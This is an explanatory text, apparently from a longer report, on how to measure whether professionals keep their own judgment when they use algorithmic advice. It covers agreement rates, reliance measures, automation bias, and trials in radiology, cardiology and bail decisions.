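It is 90% for both doctors, and both have an override rate of 10%. Yet the program changed two of Doctor A's decisions and 34 of Doctor B's. Without the program, Doctor A would have matched its answer on 88 X-rays and Doctor B on only 60. These figures add the cases in which a doctor agrees either way to those in which she moved away. Subtracting this unaided agreement from the observed rate gives:

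observed agreement − unaided agreement = moved toward − moved away

A hospital's log contains only the observed rate. Nobody can fill in the table for a single X-ray, because the doctor either saw the advice before deciding or did not.

People do not often move away from advice they would otherwise have agreed with, and Wang and Baiocchi assume in some calculations that nobody does. But monitoring could encourage such moves. If managers flag reviewers who agree too often, a reviewer may override a few recommendations she thinks are right in order to look independent.

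The meaning of "without the advice" also matters, because using the program can change how a doctor reads X-rays on her own. Wang and Baiocchi therefore separate a doctor's response the first time she sees advice from her response after seeing it on every earlier case. She might keep her own reading of an X-ray despite the program's advice in her first week, but defer to the same advice on the same X-ray a year later.

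Even a complete table would leave out what she would have done with different advice. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) consider what a person would decide in each case if the algorithm recommended yes, no, or nothing. These three yes-or-no decisions can combine in eight ways, which they group into four types of response. A person can ignore the recommendation, comply with it whichever way it goes, defy it, or switch from her own decision whenever she receives any recommendation. They set aside the last two types as unlikely unless the algorithm is badly designed or the person has perverse incentives.

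The other two types divide the cases where a doctor agrees either way. Suppose two doctors would both find a fracture unaided, and both sign the program's correct report. If the program had reported no fracture, the first would have insisted there was a fracture, while the second would have signed. The skilled doctor who doesn't look belongs with the second. All of these agreements look the same in the log, and they can easily make up most of it. This is partly why Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define a person's level of reliance only over cases where she and the machine differ.

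### How much agreement accuracy produces by itself

Two people who never speak to each other will often agree if both are usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, who compared how people and neural networks classify images, give a formula for this. If one decider is right with probability *m*, the other with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong in this share of cases:

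*m* × *p* + (1 − *m*) × (1 − *p*)

On a yes-or-no question, two deciders agree when both are right or both are wrong. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives an agreement rate of 90.5% for two deciders who are each right 95% of the time, if their errors are independent. Under the same assumption, a machine that is right 95% of the time and a person who is right 90% of the time agree on 86% of questions (85.5% where both are right and 0.5% where both are wrong).

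The person's and the machine's errors are often correlated, since a faint fracture is hard for both to detect. But their accuracies still set limits on how often they agree when the person works alone. In 100 cases, the machine makes five errors and the unaided person makes ten. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong.

| How the errors overlap | Disagreements in 100 cases | Unaided agreement |
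|---|---|---|
| The person also makes all five of the machine's errors | 5 | 95% |
| The errors are independent | 14 (on average) | 86% |
| They make no errors in common | 15 | 85% |

The same limits follow from a little algebra. Let *b* be the share of cases in which both are right. The share in which both are wrong is then 1 − 0.95 − 0.90 + *b*, or *b* − 0.85. Adding the two shares gives:

unaided agreement = 2*b* − 0.85

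The share of cases in which both are right, *b*, cannot be more than 0.90, the person's accuracy. It also cannot be less than 0.85, because the share in which both are wrong would then be negative. Unaided agreement must therefore lie between 85% and 95%.

Suppose the hospital's log shows that the person agreed with the machine in 97% of these cases. She could have agreed in at most 95% without the advice, so it must have moved at least two decisions in 100 toward the machine. If the errors are independent, the net movement is 11 in 100. If she agreed in 90% of cases, we can't tell whether the advice had any effect or in which direction. Her unaided agreement could have been 85%, with a net five decisions in 100 moving toward the machine, or 95%, with a net five moving away. It could also have been 90%, with no decisions moving or equal numbers moving in each direction. An agreement rate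 of 80% would mean that at least five decisions in 100 had moved away from the machine.

Even the 97% shows only that some decisions changed. The doctor may have looked again and changed her mind, deferred for good reasons, or signed without reading. The figure also doesn't show how she handled the cases, at least 85 of the 100, in which she would have agreed anyway.

The test works only when the person and the machine differ in accuracy. Unaided agreement can be at most 100% minus the gap between their accuracies. If both are right 95% of the time, they could make the same errors and agree in every case unaided, so an agreement rate of 100% would not prove that the machine had influenced the person. High agreement is therefore least informative when both the machine and the professionals using it are very accurate.

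The hospital would also have to know how accurate its doctors are without the program. It would probably have to measure this on other X-rays, since a doctor who has seen the program's answer can't easily forget it. An accuracy of 90% measured on 200 X-rays has a margin of error of about four percentage points, which is more than the two points by which 97% exceeds the limit.

Correcting for chance with kappa, the statistic the reviewers in Seoul used, does not solve the problem. With 86% agreement expected by chance, 90% agreement gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86), or 0.29. Geirhos and colleagues used kappa to compare deciders who had not seen each other's answers, so a positive value meant that they tended to make errors on the same images. Once the person has seen the machine's answer, a positive value could mean that she tends to make errors on the same cases as the machine,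 that she copied some of its answers, or both.

Kappa also has a ceiling. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) explains that it can never be high for two deciders whose accuracies are very different. With accuracies of 95% and 90%, two separate deciders could reach at most 0.64. Agreement of 97% gives a kappa of 0.79, which is above that maximum, so some decisions must have moved, but again the reason can't be determined from kappa.

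### Three questions about one decision

To find out whether a particular doctor kept her judgment when she signed a particular report, an investigator would need to ask:

1. What would she have decided with no advice?
2. What would she have decided if the advice had been wrong?
3. What did she do to check?

For the wrist X-ray, where the correct answer is that there is a fracture, the answers would usually be as follows.

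| | With no advice | If the program had reported no fracture | What she did to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrence | Fracture | Fracture, if she trusts her own reading | Read the X-ray |
| Persuasion | No fracture | No fracture | Looked again where the program had marked |
| Deference | Either | No fracture | Considered the program's record |
| Surrendered judgment | Either | No fracture | Nothing |

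No single question distinguishes all the ways a doctor can come to agree with the program. Asking what she would have decided alone separates concurrence from persuasion, but it makes a skilled doctor who never looked at the image seem independent. Asking what she would have done with wrong advice identifies that doctor, but groups her with the doctor whom the program persuaded, who would have missed this fracture unless something had pointed it out. To tell those two apart, the investigator has to know what each did before signing.

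For a single decision, nobody can observe what the doctor would have done without advice or with wrong advice, so researchers can only estimate this over many cases. But any checking she actually did may have left a trace. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring people to record a reason when they agree as well as when they disagree, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping.

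A recorded reason can be as uninformative as "Interaction noted, will take precautions," which doctors in Alabama often chose. But some reasons are hard to give without looking at the case. If the program marked only the front view and a doctor writes that the line breaks the edge of the bone in the side view, the doctor has almost certainly opened the side view.

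## Recording the person's own judgment first

Asking a doctor for her decision before she sees a program's answer is the most direct way to find out what she would have decided without it. The estimate-advice-estimate procedure does this for quantities, and researchers can also do it for yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture.

### Eight possible sequences

In this sequential design, the person records an initial judgment, sees the advice and then makes a final decision. Each of the three can be right or wrong, so there are eight possible sequences. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) name the four in which the initial judgment differs from the advice. In *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) name all eight. The last column below shows how 500 X-rays might divide among these sequences for Dr Hall,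 an invented doctor.

| Initial judgment | Advice | Final decision | Schemmer and colleagues | Cabitza and colleagues | Dr Hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 49 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 7 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 13 |
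| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 31 |
| Right | Right | Right | – | Beneficial reliance | 390 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | – | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | – | Detrimental reliance | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | – | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |

The names can mislead. For example, "beneficial over-reliance" only means that the person gave up a wrong answer for the machine's right one, which most people would not call over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis compare several such schemes and note that there has been little research on how far they agree or how valid they are in different fields.

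Recording the initial judgment corrects a mistake in an older way of counting over-reliance. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, explain that many studies recorded only the advice and the final decision, and treated every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. By that count, Dr Hall over-relied on the program 41 times, but in 10 of those cases she had made the same mistake before seeing its advice.

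### The reliance level

Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the machine's answer when it differs from her own:

reliance level = disagreements in which she adopts the advice / all disagreements

Dr Hall's first answer differs from the program's on 100 X-rays, and she switches to the program's answer on 80 of them (49 + 31), so her reliance level is 80%. An ordinary hospital log would show only that her final answer matched the program's on 480 of 500 X-rays, or 96%.

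The reliance level is undefined when the person and the machine already agree, because she gives the same answer whether she follows the machine's advice or her own judgment.

If people never abandon an answer that the machine shares, the agreement rate depends on the reliance level in a simple way:

final agreement = initial agreement + reliance level × (1 − initial agreement)

For Dr Hall this is 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.20, or 96%. A colleague who also started by agreeing with the program on 80% of X-rays but never changed her mind would finish at 80%, and one who always switched to the program's answer would finish at 100%. If both had started at 98%, they would finish at 98% and 100%, and an auditor could hardly tell them apart by agreement alone. Their reliance levels would still be 0% and 100%, but with so few disagreements, measuring them precisely would take many X-rays.

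The 20 cases in which Dr Hall made her own answer final despite contrary advice are the most useful for the question of control, because she had recorded that answer before the advice arrived. An override in a hospital log doesn't show that the doctor's view came first, since she may have formed it in reaction to the recommendation. The evidence still depends on Dr Hall having read the X-rays, which researchers can partly check by comparing her initial answers with the correct ones.

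### Following right advice and resisting wrong advice

A reliance level of 80% might be sensible or reckless, depending on which advice the person followed. Schemmer and colleagues therefore divide the disagreements by who was right. Relative AI reliance covers the cases in which the person was initially wrong and the machine was right:

relative AI reliance = wrong answers she corrects / all her wrong answers that meet right advice

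Relative self-reliance covers the cases in which she was initially right and the machine was wrong:

relative self-reliance = right answers she keeps / all her right answers that meet wrong advice

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a person who always ended up with the better of the two answers would score 1 on both. Dr Hall's relative AI reliance is 49 / 56, or 0.88, and her relative self-reliance is 13 / 44, or 0.30. She accepts most of the program's corrections but also gives up most of her own right answers when the program gives a different answer.

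Neither figure means much without the other. If a doctor settled every disagreement at random, following the program with probability *g*, her relative AI reliance would be about *g* and her relative self-reliance about 1 − *g*, so the two would add up to about 1 however often she followed it. Dr Hall's add up to 1.17. The extra 0.17 is the difference between how often she follows right advice (88%) and how often she follows wrong advice (70%), which shows that she has some ability to tell them apart.

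Researchers often test whether explaining a machine's advice improves this ability, with mixed results. Casolin and colleagues report that Schemmer and colleagues found that highlighting the features behind the advice raised relative AI reliance but did not significantly change relative self-reliance. In their own study of 274 participants, Casolin and colleagues found that explanations containing examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice, even though they seemed to make the AI easier to understand.

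In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in words raised the share of appropriate responses by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But participants overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that was not significant. The explanations seem to have made people a little more willing to follow the AI, and there was no evidence that they made people better at judging when to follow it.

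### Technology dominance

Cabitza and colleagues start from the same four sequences but measure technology dominance, the extent to which a system's advice prevails over the person's own judgment, for better or worse. They use odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides one set of odds by another. With *N* as the total number of cases, the formulas are:

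automation bias = [abandoned / (*N* − abandoned)] ÷ [kept / (*N* − kept)]

detrimental algorithmic aversion = [uncorrected / (*N* − uncorrected)] ÷ [corrected / (*N* − corrected)]

In the first formula, "abandoned" and "kept" count the right answers that the person gave up or kept when the advice was wrong. In the second, "uncorrected" and "corrected" count the wrong answers that the person kept or changed when the advice was right. Dr Hall's automation bias is (31 / 469) ÷ (13 / 487), or 2.48, and her detrimental algorithmic aversion is (7 / 493) ÷ (49 / 451), or 0.13. An automation bias above 1 means that, when the advice is wrong, the person gives up right answers more often than not.

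Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, prefer these ratios to relative AI reliance and self-reliance, partly because the ratios use the whole sample and not just the disagreements. In practice, the agreements add very little. If Dr Hall and the program agreed on 4,000 X-rays instead of 400, her automation bias would fall only from 2.48 to 2.40, because the ratio mostly compares the 31 answers she abandoned with the 13 she kept.

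For the same reason, an automation bias of 1 corresponds to a relative self-reliance of 0.5, where the person abandons as many right answers as she keeps. Campagner and colleagues write that it corresponds to a relative self-reliance of 0, but that doesn't follow from their formula. Anyone who used their figure to convert one measure into the other would wrongly conclude that a person with an automation bias of 1 never holds out against wrong advice.

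### Too much reliance or the wrong cases

A person can lose accuracy by following the machine's advice too often, too rarely, or in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues separate these errors by comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, advice and initial judgment and makes the best possible use of them.

Suppose that of Dr Hall's 100 disagreements with the program, 60 concern clear images and 40 blurred ones. The program is right on 48 of the clear images but only 8 of the blurred ones, perhaps because its developers trained it on clear images. Dr Hall's initial judgment is right on the other 12 clear images and 32 blurred ones. If the clarity of the image is the only clue to who is right, the possible scores are as follows.

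| How the disagreements are settled | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always Dr Hall's initial judgment | 44 |
| Always the program (the baseline) | 56 |
| What Dr Hall does: follows it on 55 clear and 25 blurred images | 62 |
| The best anyone could do while following it 80 times | 68 |
| Follow it on all clear images and no blurred ones (the benchmark) | 80 |

The baseline is the better of the two scores that need no judgment about individual cases. The benchmark is 24 answers higher, and this is the most that combining the doctor and the program can add. Dr Hall's shortfall of 18 answers then splits into two parts:

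reliance loss = (80 − 68) / 24 = 0.50

discrimination loss = (68 − 62) / 24 = 0.25

She loses half of the possible gain because she follows the program 80 times when the ideal number is 60. She loses another quarter because she doesn't always choose the right cases. The remaining quarter is her gain over the program alone.

Her colleague Dr Reed receives the same X-rays, starts with the same initial answers and follows the program 60 times, on 40 clear images and 20 blurred ones. Her reliance loss is 0. But she gets only 56 answers right, so her discrimination loss is 1, and she could have scored as well by copying the program every time.

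Dr Reed's own judgment settled 40 of the disagreements and Dr Hall's settled 20, though a manager who cared only about results would prefer Dr Hall. Their scores don't show which of them has more control. This is one reason to separate reliance from decision quality, as Schöffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) recommend in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*.

Guo and colleagues measure the losses in points scored because the reliance level alone can exaggerate a problem. If the doctor and the program were equally likely to be right in every disputed case, how often she followed the program's advice would affect who decided but not how accurate the decisions were.

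They applied the method to three earlier experiments. One, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), gave people multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test and advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. In the reanalysis, people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

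In another experiment, by Lai and Tan (2019), participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Telling them how accurate the AI was led to less discrimination loss than showing them a heatmap of the words behind its prediction, and about the same reliance loss. The AI was so much better at the task than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their initial judgments. An experiment like this therefore reveals little about whether people can combine their own judgment with a machine's.

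The hardest part of the method is setting the benchmark. In the X-ray example, the image is either clear or blurred, but real cases differ in many ways. If researchers treat every case as unique, the ideal decision-maker appears to know who is right each time and scores 100 out of 100, which no doctor could match. Guo and colleagues use this score as an upper limit and group similar cases to get a lower limit. Their conclusions held under both. The method also covers only a choice between two answers, so it can't yet handle estimates that fall between the person's and the machine's.

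### High agreement with little influence

Campagner and colleagues compared agreement with influence in four medical tasks. In each, doctors recorded their own diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis, and then gave a final one. The tasks were finding lesions and rating inflammation in endoscopy videos, reading ECGs, finding fractures in spinal X-rays, and finding injuries in knee MRI scans.

Their influence index is the agreement between the final decision and the AI minus the agreement between the initial judgment and the AI, both corrected for chance. A value of 0 means that the doctors' final decisions agreed with the AI no more than their initial judgments did.

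| Task | Doctors | Final agreement | Changed to the AI's answer | Other changes | Influence index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy | 274 | 81% | 7% | 1% | 0.13 |
| ECG | 21 | 79% | 10% | 0% | 0.18 |
| X-ray | 7 | 72% | 19% | 5% | 0.27 |
| MRI | 12 | 71% | 3% | 3% | 0.00 |

The X-ray and MRI doctors agreed with the AI almost equally often, but the AI had the most influence on the X-ray doctors and apparently none on the MRI doctors. The other columns show that about 19% of the X-ray decisions moved to the AI's answer and 5% moved away from it, so agreement must have risen from about 58% to 72%. For the MRI scans, changes toward and away from the AI's answer cancelled out. The radiologists were right 79% of the time alone and the AI 80% of the time, so if their errors were independent, they would have agreed on 67% of scans without seeing each other's answers.

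Endoscopy had the highest agreement, but its influence index was less than half that of the X-ray task. Ranking the four groups of doctors by agreement would therefore place the X-ray doctors among the more independent, even though they changed their answers most.

The exact figures are uncertain. The X-ray study had only seven doctors and 12 images. The MRI study's pooled influence index of 0 is hard to reconcile with its subgroup results. When Campagner and colleagues divided the radiologists by expertise, confidence, skill and type of advice, every subgroup had an index between 0.03 and 0.18. But even the highest of these is below the X-ray study's 0.27, so the difference between the two studies probably holds.

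The doctors also didn't give way to wrong advice as readily as Dr Hall did. Of the four tasks, the ECGs had the highest automation bias ratio, at 0.30, which means that when the AI was wrong, doctors abandoned about three right answers for every ten they kept. When the MRI radiologists were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their own answer about seven times as often as they changed it. They clearly retained control in those cases, but this didn't help their patients.

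The averages also hide differences between doctors. ECG novices who received advice without explanations changed about one answer in four, always to the AI's answer, while experts changed fewer than one in ten. Novices have more to learn from good advice, so their higher rate doesn't necessarily mean they had stopped thinking.

Campagner and colleagues' measure of appropriate reliance also covers cases in which the doctor and the AI agreed from the start. It counts a case as a success if both were right and the doctor became more confident, or if both were wrong and she became less confident. This can show that the advice affected her confidence even when her answer stayed the same, but not whether she would have kept that answer if the AI had disagreed.

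### Whether asking changes the answer

The main objection to the sequential design is that people may treat advice differently once they have committed to an answer. They may defend that answer to stay consistent, or they may not want to reopen a finished case. Reliance measured this way might then be a poor guide to how much the same people rely on advice at work, where the recommendation is on the screen from the start.

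Older research on human advice suggests that forming an opinion matters more than writing it down. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2011), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, had students estimate the calories in foods with the help of other people's estimates. In the first of three experiments, 34 students gave their own estimate for each food, saw five from other people and then gave a final one. Another 33 saw six estimates, but a letter replaced the food's name, so they couldn't form a view of their own.

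The students who knew the food kept their initial estimate 52.5% of the time, and their final estimates were off by 76.2 calories on average. Those who didn't know the food were off by 66.0 calories. They were less confident but more accurate, because they weighted the estimates more equally.

In the next experiment, the students who knew the food did not have to record an initial estimate. If recording it had made them stubborn, their final estimates should now have been more accurate. They were off by 76.0 calories, almost the same as before, while those who didn't know the food were off by 66.1. Knowing the food seems to have been enough for them to form an opinion and favour advice close to it. This is some evidence that the sequential design doesn't make people stubborn by having them record an estimate first, at least if they would have formed an opinion anyway.

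The third experiment suggests that it matters whether people see the advice before forming their own judgment. Some students first made an estimate from the advice alone and only then learned the name of the food. They changed their estimate about 80% of the time, but their final answers were closer to the average of the advice than those of students who had known the food from the start, and more accurate (off by 66.2 calories against 78.2). Seeing the advice first influenced what they later took to be their own opinion. In a workplace where the recommendation comes first, staff may therefore follow it more than a sequential test suggests.

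*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of recording one's own judgment first with 19 veterinary radiologists at a pet healthcare company. Each examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the X-rays. The other eight recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's results and could then revise them.

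Radiologists who saw the AI's assessment from the start agreed with it on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who judged first. The gap was wider for findings that the AI flagged as present, at 71% compared with 65%. Seeing the AI's assessment first made radiologists more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. On the findings where experts most often agree, radiologists who saw it first were right 96% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 94% for those who judged first. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. With so few radiologists, most of these differences are uncertain.

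The radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of 10,560 findings, equivalent to about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. Their reliance level was therefore about 5%, even though their agreement rate was 89%.

A radiologist could have reached even that 89% agreement with the AI by clicking through all 40 X-rays without changing an answer, because the AI flagged only 11% of findings and the form had "no" preselected for every finding.

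The reliance level of 5% may partly reflect reluctance to revise rather than strong independence. Revising meant going back to an X-ray the radiologist had just finished, and Fogliato and colleagues cite research suggesting that people find it hard to reverse a decision and burdensome to reopen one. The group that saw the AI's results first was also more likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, which may mean they considered its results more seriously. Some of the radiologists who judged first may have weighed the AI's results and rejected them, while others may barely have looked at them.

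### The heart-sound trial

A trial published in November 2026 casts doubt on the idea that recording a judgment always makes people hold on to it. Without that assumption, researchers cannot treat the measured reliance level as a minimum. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) played 40 recorded heart sounds to 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students, who classified each sound as normal or abnormal with an AI's help.

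The participants were told that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests. Half saw its answer before hearing the recording. The other half classified the sound first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The researchers had set the AI's answers to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

Schlicker and colleagues expected participants who judged before seeing the AI's advice to be better at rejecting wrong advice. Over the whole trial, the groups did about equally well. But in the last block, those who judged first were right 52% of the time, and those who saw the AI's advice first were right 65% of the time. Because the AI was wrong on every recording in that block, these percentages are also the groups' override rates.

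Unassisted accuracy in the group that judged first did not decline significantly during the trial, so this wasn't a failure of skill. In the last block, participants' initial answers were more accurate than the answers they gave after seeing the advice, so they must have switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Their initial accuracy also suggests that they kept taking the first question seriously, rather than entering anything while they waited for the AI.

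Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants doubted themselves more than the AI. Their confidence in their initial answers fell during the trial even though their accuracy held up, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterward, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. Someone who records an answer and then repeatedly sees a supposedly 96% accurate system contradict it may well conclude that she is bad at the task. People who see the AI's answer first may notice fewer such contradictions, because that answer has already influenced what they hear.

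The 12.5-point gap in the last block is not firm evidence that judging first does harm. Its standard error is about 7 points, so the gap could be due to chance, although the overall pattern across the four blocks did differ significantly between the groups. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as a sign that the system was failing, and the groups may have reacted differently to the mismatch. Few real systems go from 90% accuracy to 0% within 40 cases.

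Earlier experiments on judging first also had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues mention one in which people who judged first relied less on wrong advice, one in which they predicted slightly better, and one in which the order made no detectable difference. That last experiment, which Fogliato and other colleagues published in 2021, asked people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested. Guo and colleagues reanalysed it and found that judging first brought people closer to the ideal level of reliance but made them slightly worse at choosing when to follow the AI.

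So no standard correction can turn a reliance level from a sequential test into one for ordinary work. A hospital could avoid the problem by having its doctors always judge first, since the test and the work would then be the same. This may add less time than expected. The veterinary radiologists who judged first took a median of 139 seconds per X-ray, compared with 152 for the others, though the times varied too much to show that either order was faster.

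### What a changed answer can mean

When Dr Hall changes her answer to match the program's, the record still doesn't show whether she was persuaded by the program, deferred to it or surrendered her judgment.

If Dr Hall read the X-ray before she answered, her initial judgment rules out one kind of surrender, because she has assessed the case at least once, unlike a doctor who signs a finished report unread. But she can still surrender afterward by dropping her assessment without a reason. Some participants in the heart-sound trial probably did this, since they gave up right answers for advice that was always wrong. Some may equally have listened again and honestly come to hear a murmur that wasn't there.

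Dr Hall changed her answer in 88% of disagreements where the program was right and 70% where it was wrong. The two figures would be about the same if she had given way at random, so the gap is some evidence that she looked at the X-rays again. But she could also produce it without a second look, by giving way whenever she had felt unsure. Doctors are presumably wrong more often when they are unsure, so the program would more often be right in those cases. Researchers can partly check for this by asking how confident she is in her initial answer. If she still follows right advice more often than wrong advice in cases where she was equally confident, she more likely took a second look.

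## Comparing decisions made with and without the advice

Asking people for an initial judgment may change how they treat the advice, so some researchers don't ask for one. Instead, they have the system produce a recommendation for every case but show it to staff for only a random half. Because the split is random, the two halves should differ only in whether staff saw the advice.

The system still calculates the recommendations it hides from staff, so an analyst can count how often staff made the recommended choice without seeing it. Ordinary workplace logs lack this measure of unaided agreement. If staff match the recommendation in 95% of cases when they see it and in 93% when they don't, showing it has moved a net two decisions in 100 toward the recommendation.

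### The bail trial in Dane County

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe what they believe is the first real-world randomised trial of a risk score in judges' decisions, conducted in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest there, a court commissioner holds a short hearing and decides whether the person can go free before trial just by signing a promise to return to court (a signature bond) or must first deposit money (cash bail).

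The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A second formula combines the scores with local policy and recommends a signature bond or cash bail. Court staff calculated the scores and recommendation for everyone, but the commissioner received a printout of them, along with the history behind them, only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk assigned the numbers in order of arrival, and prosecutors could not manipulate them.

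The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the commissioners' decisions with the recommendations in 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the trial's cases.

| | Recommendation hidden (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
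| Tool recommended cash bail, commissioner chose a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Tool recommended a signature bond, commissioner chose cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Agreement rate | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Showing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. The standard error is 2.0, so the true effect is probably between 2 and 10 points.

### Which decisions moved

The 5.6 points are a net figure, so some decisions may also have moved away from the recommendation. If none did, the four-cell analysis is complete: the tool moved 5.6% of decisions to match its recommendation, 69.9% would have matched it anyway, and in 24.5% the commissioner still decided against it.

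Without that assumption, the share of decisions that changed could fall anywhere in a very wide range. The agreement rates would be the same if 30.1% of decisions had moved toward the recommendation and 24.5% had moved away, meaning that more than half had changed. That extreme is hard to believe, because it would mean that commissioners never kept a decision that differed from the recommendation. But some movement away is plausible. For example, the printout might show a commissioner that someone's past offences were all minor and lead her to reject a recommendation of cash bail that she would otherwise have matched.

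Even if seeing a recommendation never moved a commissioner away from it, the trial can only give the odds that it changed a particular decision. When the tool recommended cash bail, commissioners imposed it in 43.3% of cases where the recommendation was hidden and 51.6% where it was shown. So about one in six of the people who received cash bail after commissioners saw that recommendation (8.3 / 51.6), or about 28 of 173, would have received a signature bond without it. When the tool recommended a signature bond, commissioners imposed one in 85.1% of cases without the recommendation shown and 88.6% with it shown, so only about one in 26 agreements with a shown recommendation was due to the tool.

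The trial also gives a rough estimate of average reliance, even though no one recorded the commissioners' first answers. Without seeing the tool's recommendation, commissioners would have disagreed with it in 30.1% of cases. Showing it to them reduced disagreement by 5.6 percentage points, so they switched to the tool's answer in about 19% of the cases where they would have disagreed, again assuming that seeing the recommendation never moved anyone away from it.

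### Effects that cancel out

Imai and colleagues found that the tool had little average effect on the commissioners' decisions, despite the rise in agreement. The tool moved some decisions toward cash bail and others toward signature bonds, and these changes cancelled out, so commissioners chose a signature bond in exactly 705 cases in each half. An analyst who looked only at the share of people given cash bail would have concluded that the tool did almost nothing.

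Comparing agreement rates solves this problem, but averages can still hide other differences. Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the tool made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for higher-risk men. By their counts, 84% of women received signature bonds when the tool was shown, compared with 79% when it was not. For men, the share was 72% with the tool and 74% without it. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

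Officials can also respond very differently to the same tool. In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, the American Constitution Society (2018) reported that risk tools had little or no effect on incarceration rates, but that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed them. In Dane County, an overall effect of about six points could come from all the commissioners occasionally changing a decision to match the recommendation, or from one commissioner who handled a fifth of the cases and copied every recommendation while the others ignored the tool. A county could check for this by calculating each commissioner's agreement rate.

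The effect was larger for some defendants than the average suggests. In the full trial, summarised in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), 45% of people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime received a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout, compared with 58% when she didn't. Most of the difference was made up by cash bail of $500 or less. An earlier report on the same trial (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) found that the type and amount of bail varied much less from case to case when commissioners had the printout. The tool therefore also made decisions more alike, an influence that neither average would show.

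Prosecutors and defence lawyers saw the printout whenever the commissioner did. Some decisions may have changed because a lawyer used the score to make a better argument, and a commissioner who weighed that argument was still exercising her judgment.

### Radiologists, recruiters and lenders

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had the same professional radiologists make judgments with and without an AI's predictions. This removes the risk that one group happens to be more skilled than the other. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but patient information that the AI lacked did.

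Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists used the AI's predictions but made two errors. They gave the predictions too little weight, and they treated them as independent of what they already knew. Suppose a doctor starts with even odds that a patient is ill, and the scan raises her estimate to 70%. The AI, working from the same scan, also says 70%. If these were two independent pieces of evidence, the odds would be 7/3 × 7/3, or about 5.4 to 1, and she should be 84% sure. But if both estimates rest on the same faint shadow, she should stay at about 70%. Giving the AI too little weight leaves her own judgment dominant, but treating its prediction as independent makes her more confident without new information, and an override rate would not detect that second error.

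An experimenter can also have a reader judge the same image twice, once with the advice and once without. The reader needs to have forgotten the image before the second reading. If a radiologist would change 5% of her answers on a second reading without any AI, some of the changes between her two sets of decisions come from her own inconsistency rather than the advice. The experimenter can measure this inconsistency by having some images read twice without advice.

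A third approach is to vary the advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre of 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI or a biased one. If they had ignored the advice completely, their decisions should have been about the same with either AI.

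The centre's summaries give different impressions of the result. The EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that the professionals had "largely ignored AI advice". A year later, the EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasised that they were just as likely to follow the AI whether or not it was programmed to be fair, and concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. Both descriptions could be true, since people who rarely follow any advice will follow good and bad advice about equally often. But in that case, equal rates would be weak evidence of uncritical acceptance. The advice did have some influence, since the fair AI reduced gender bias but didn't eliminate it.

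### A new rule in Kentucky

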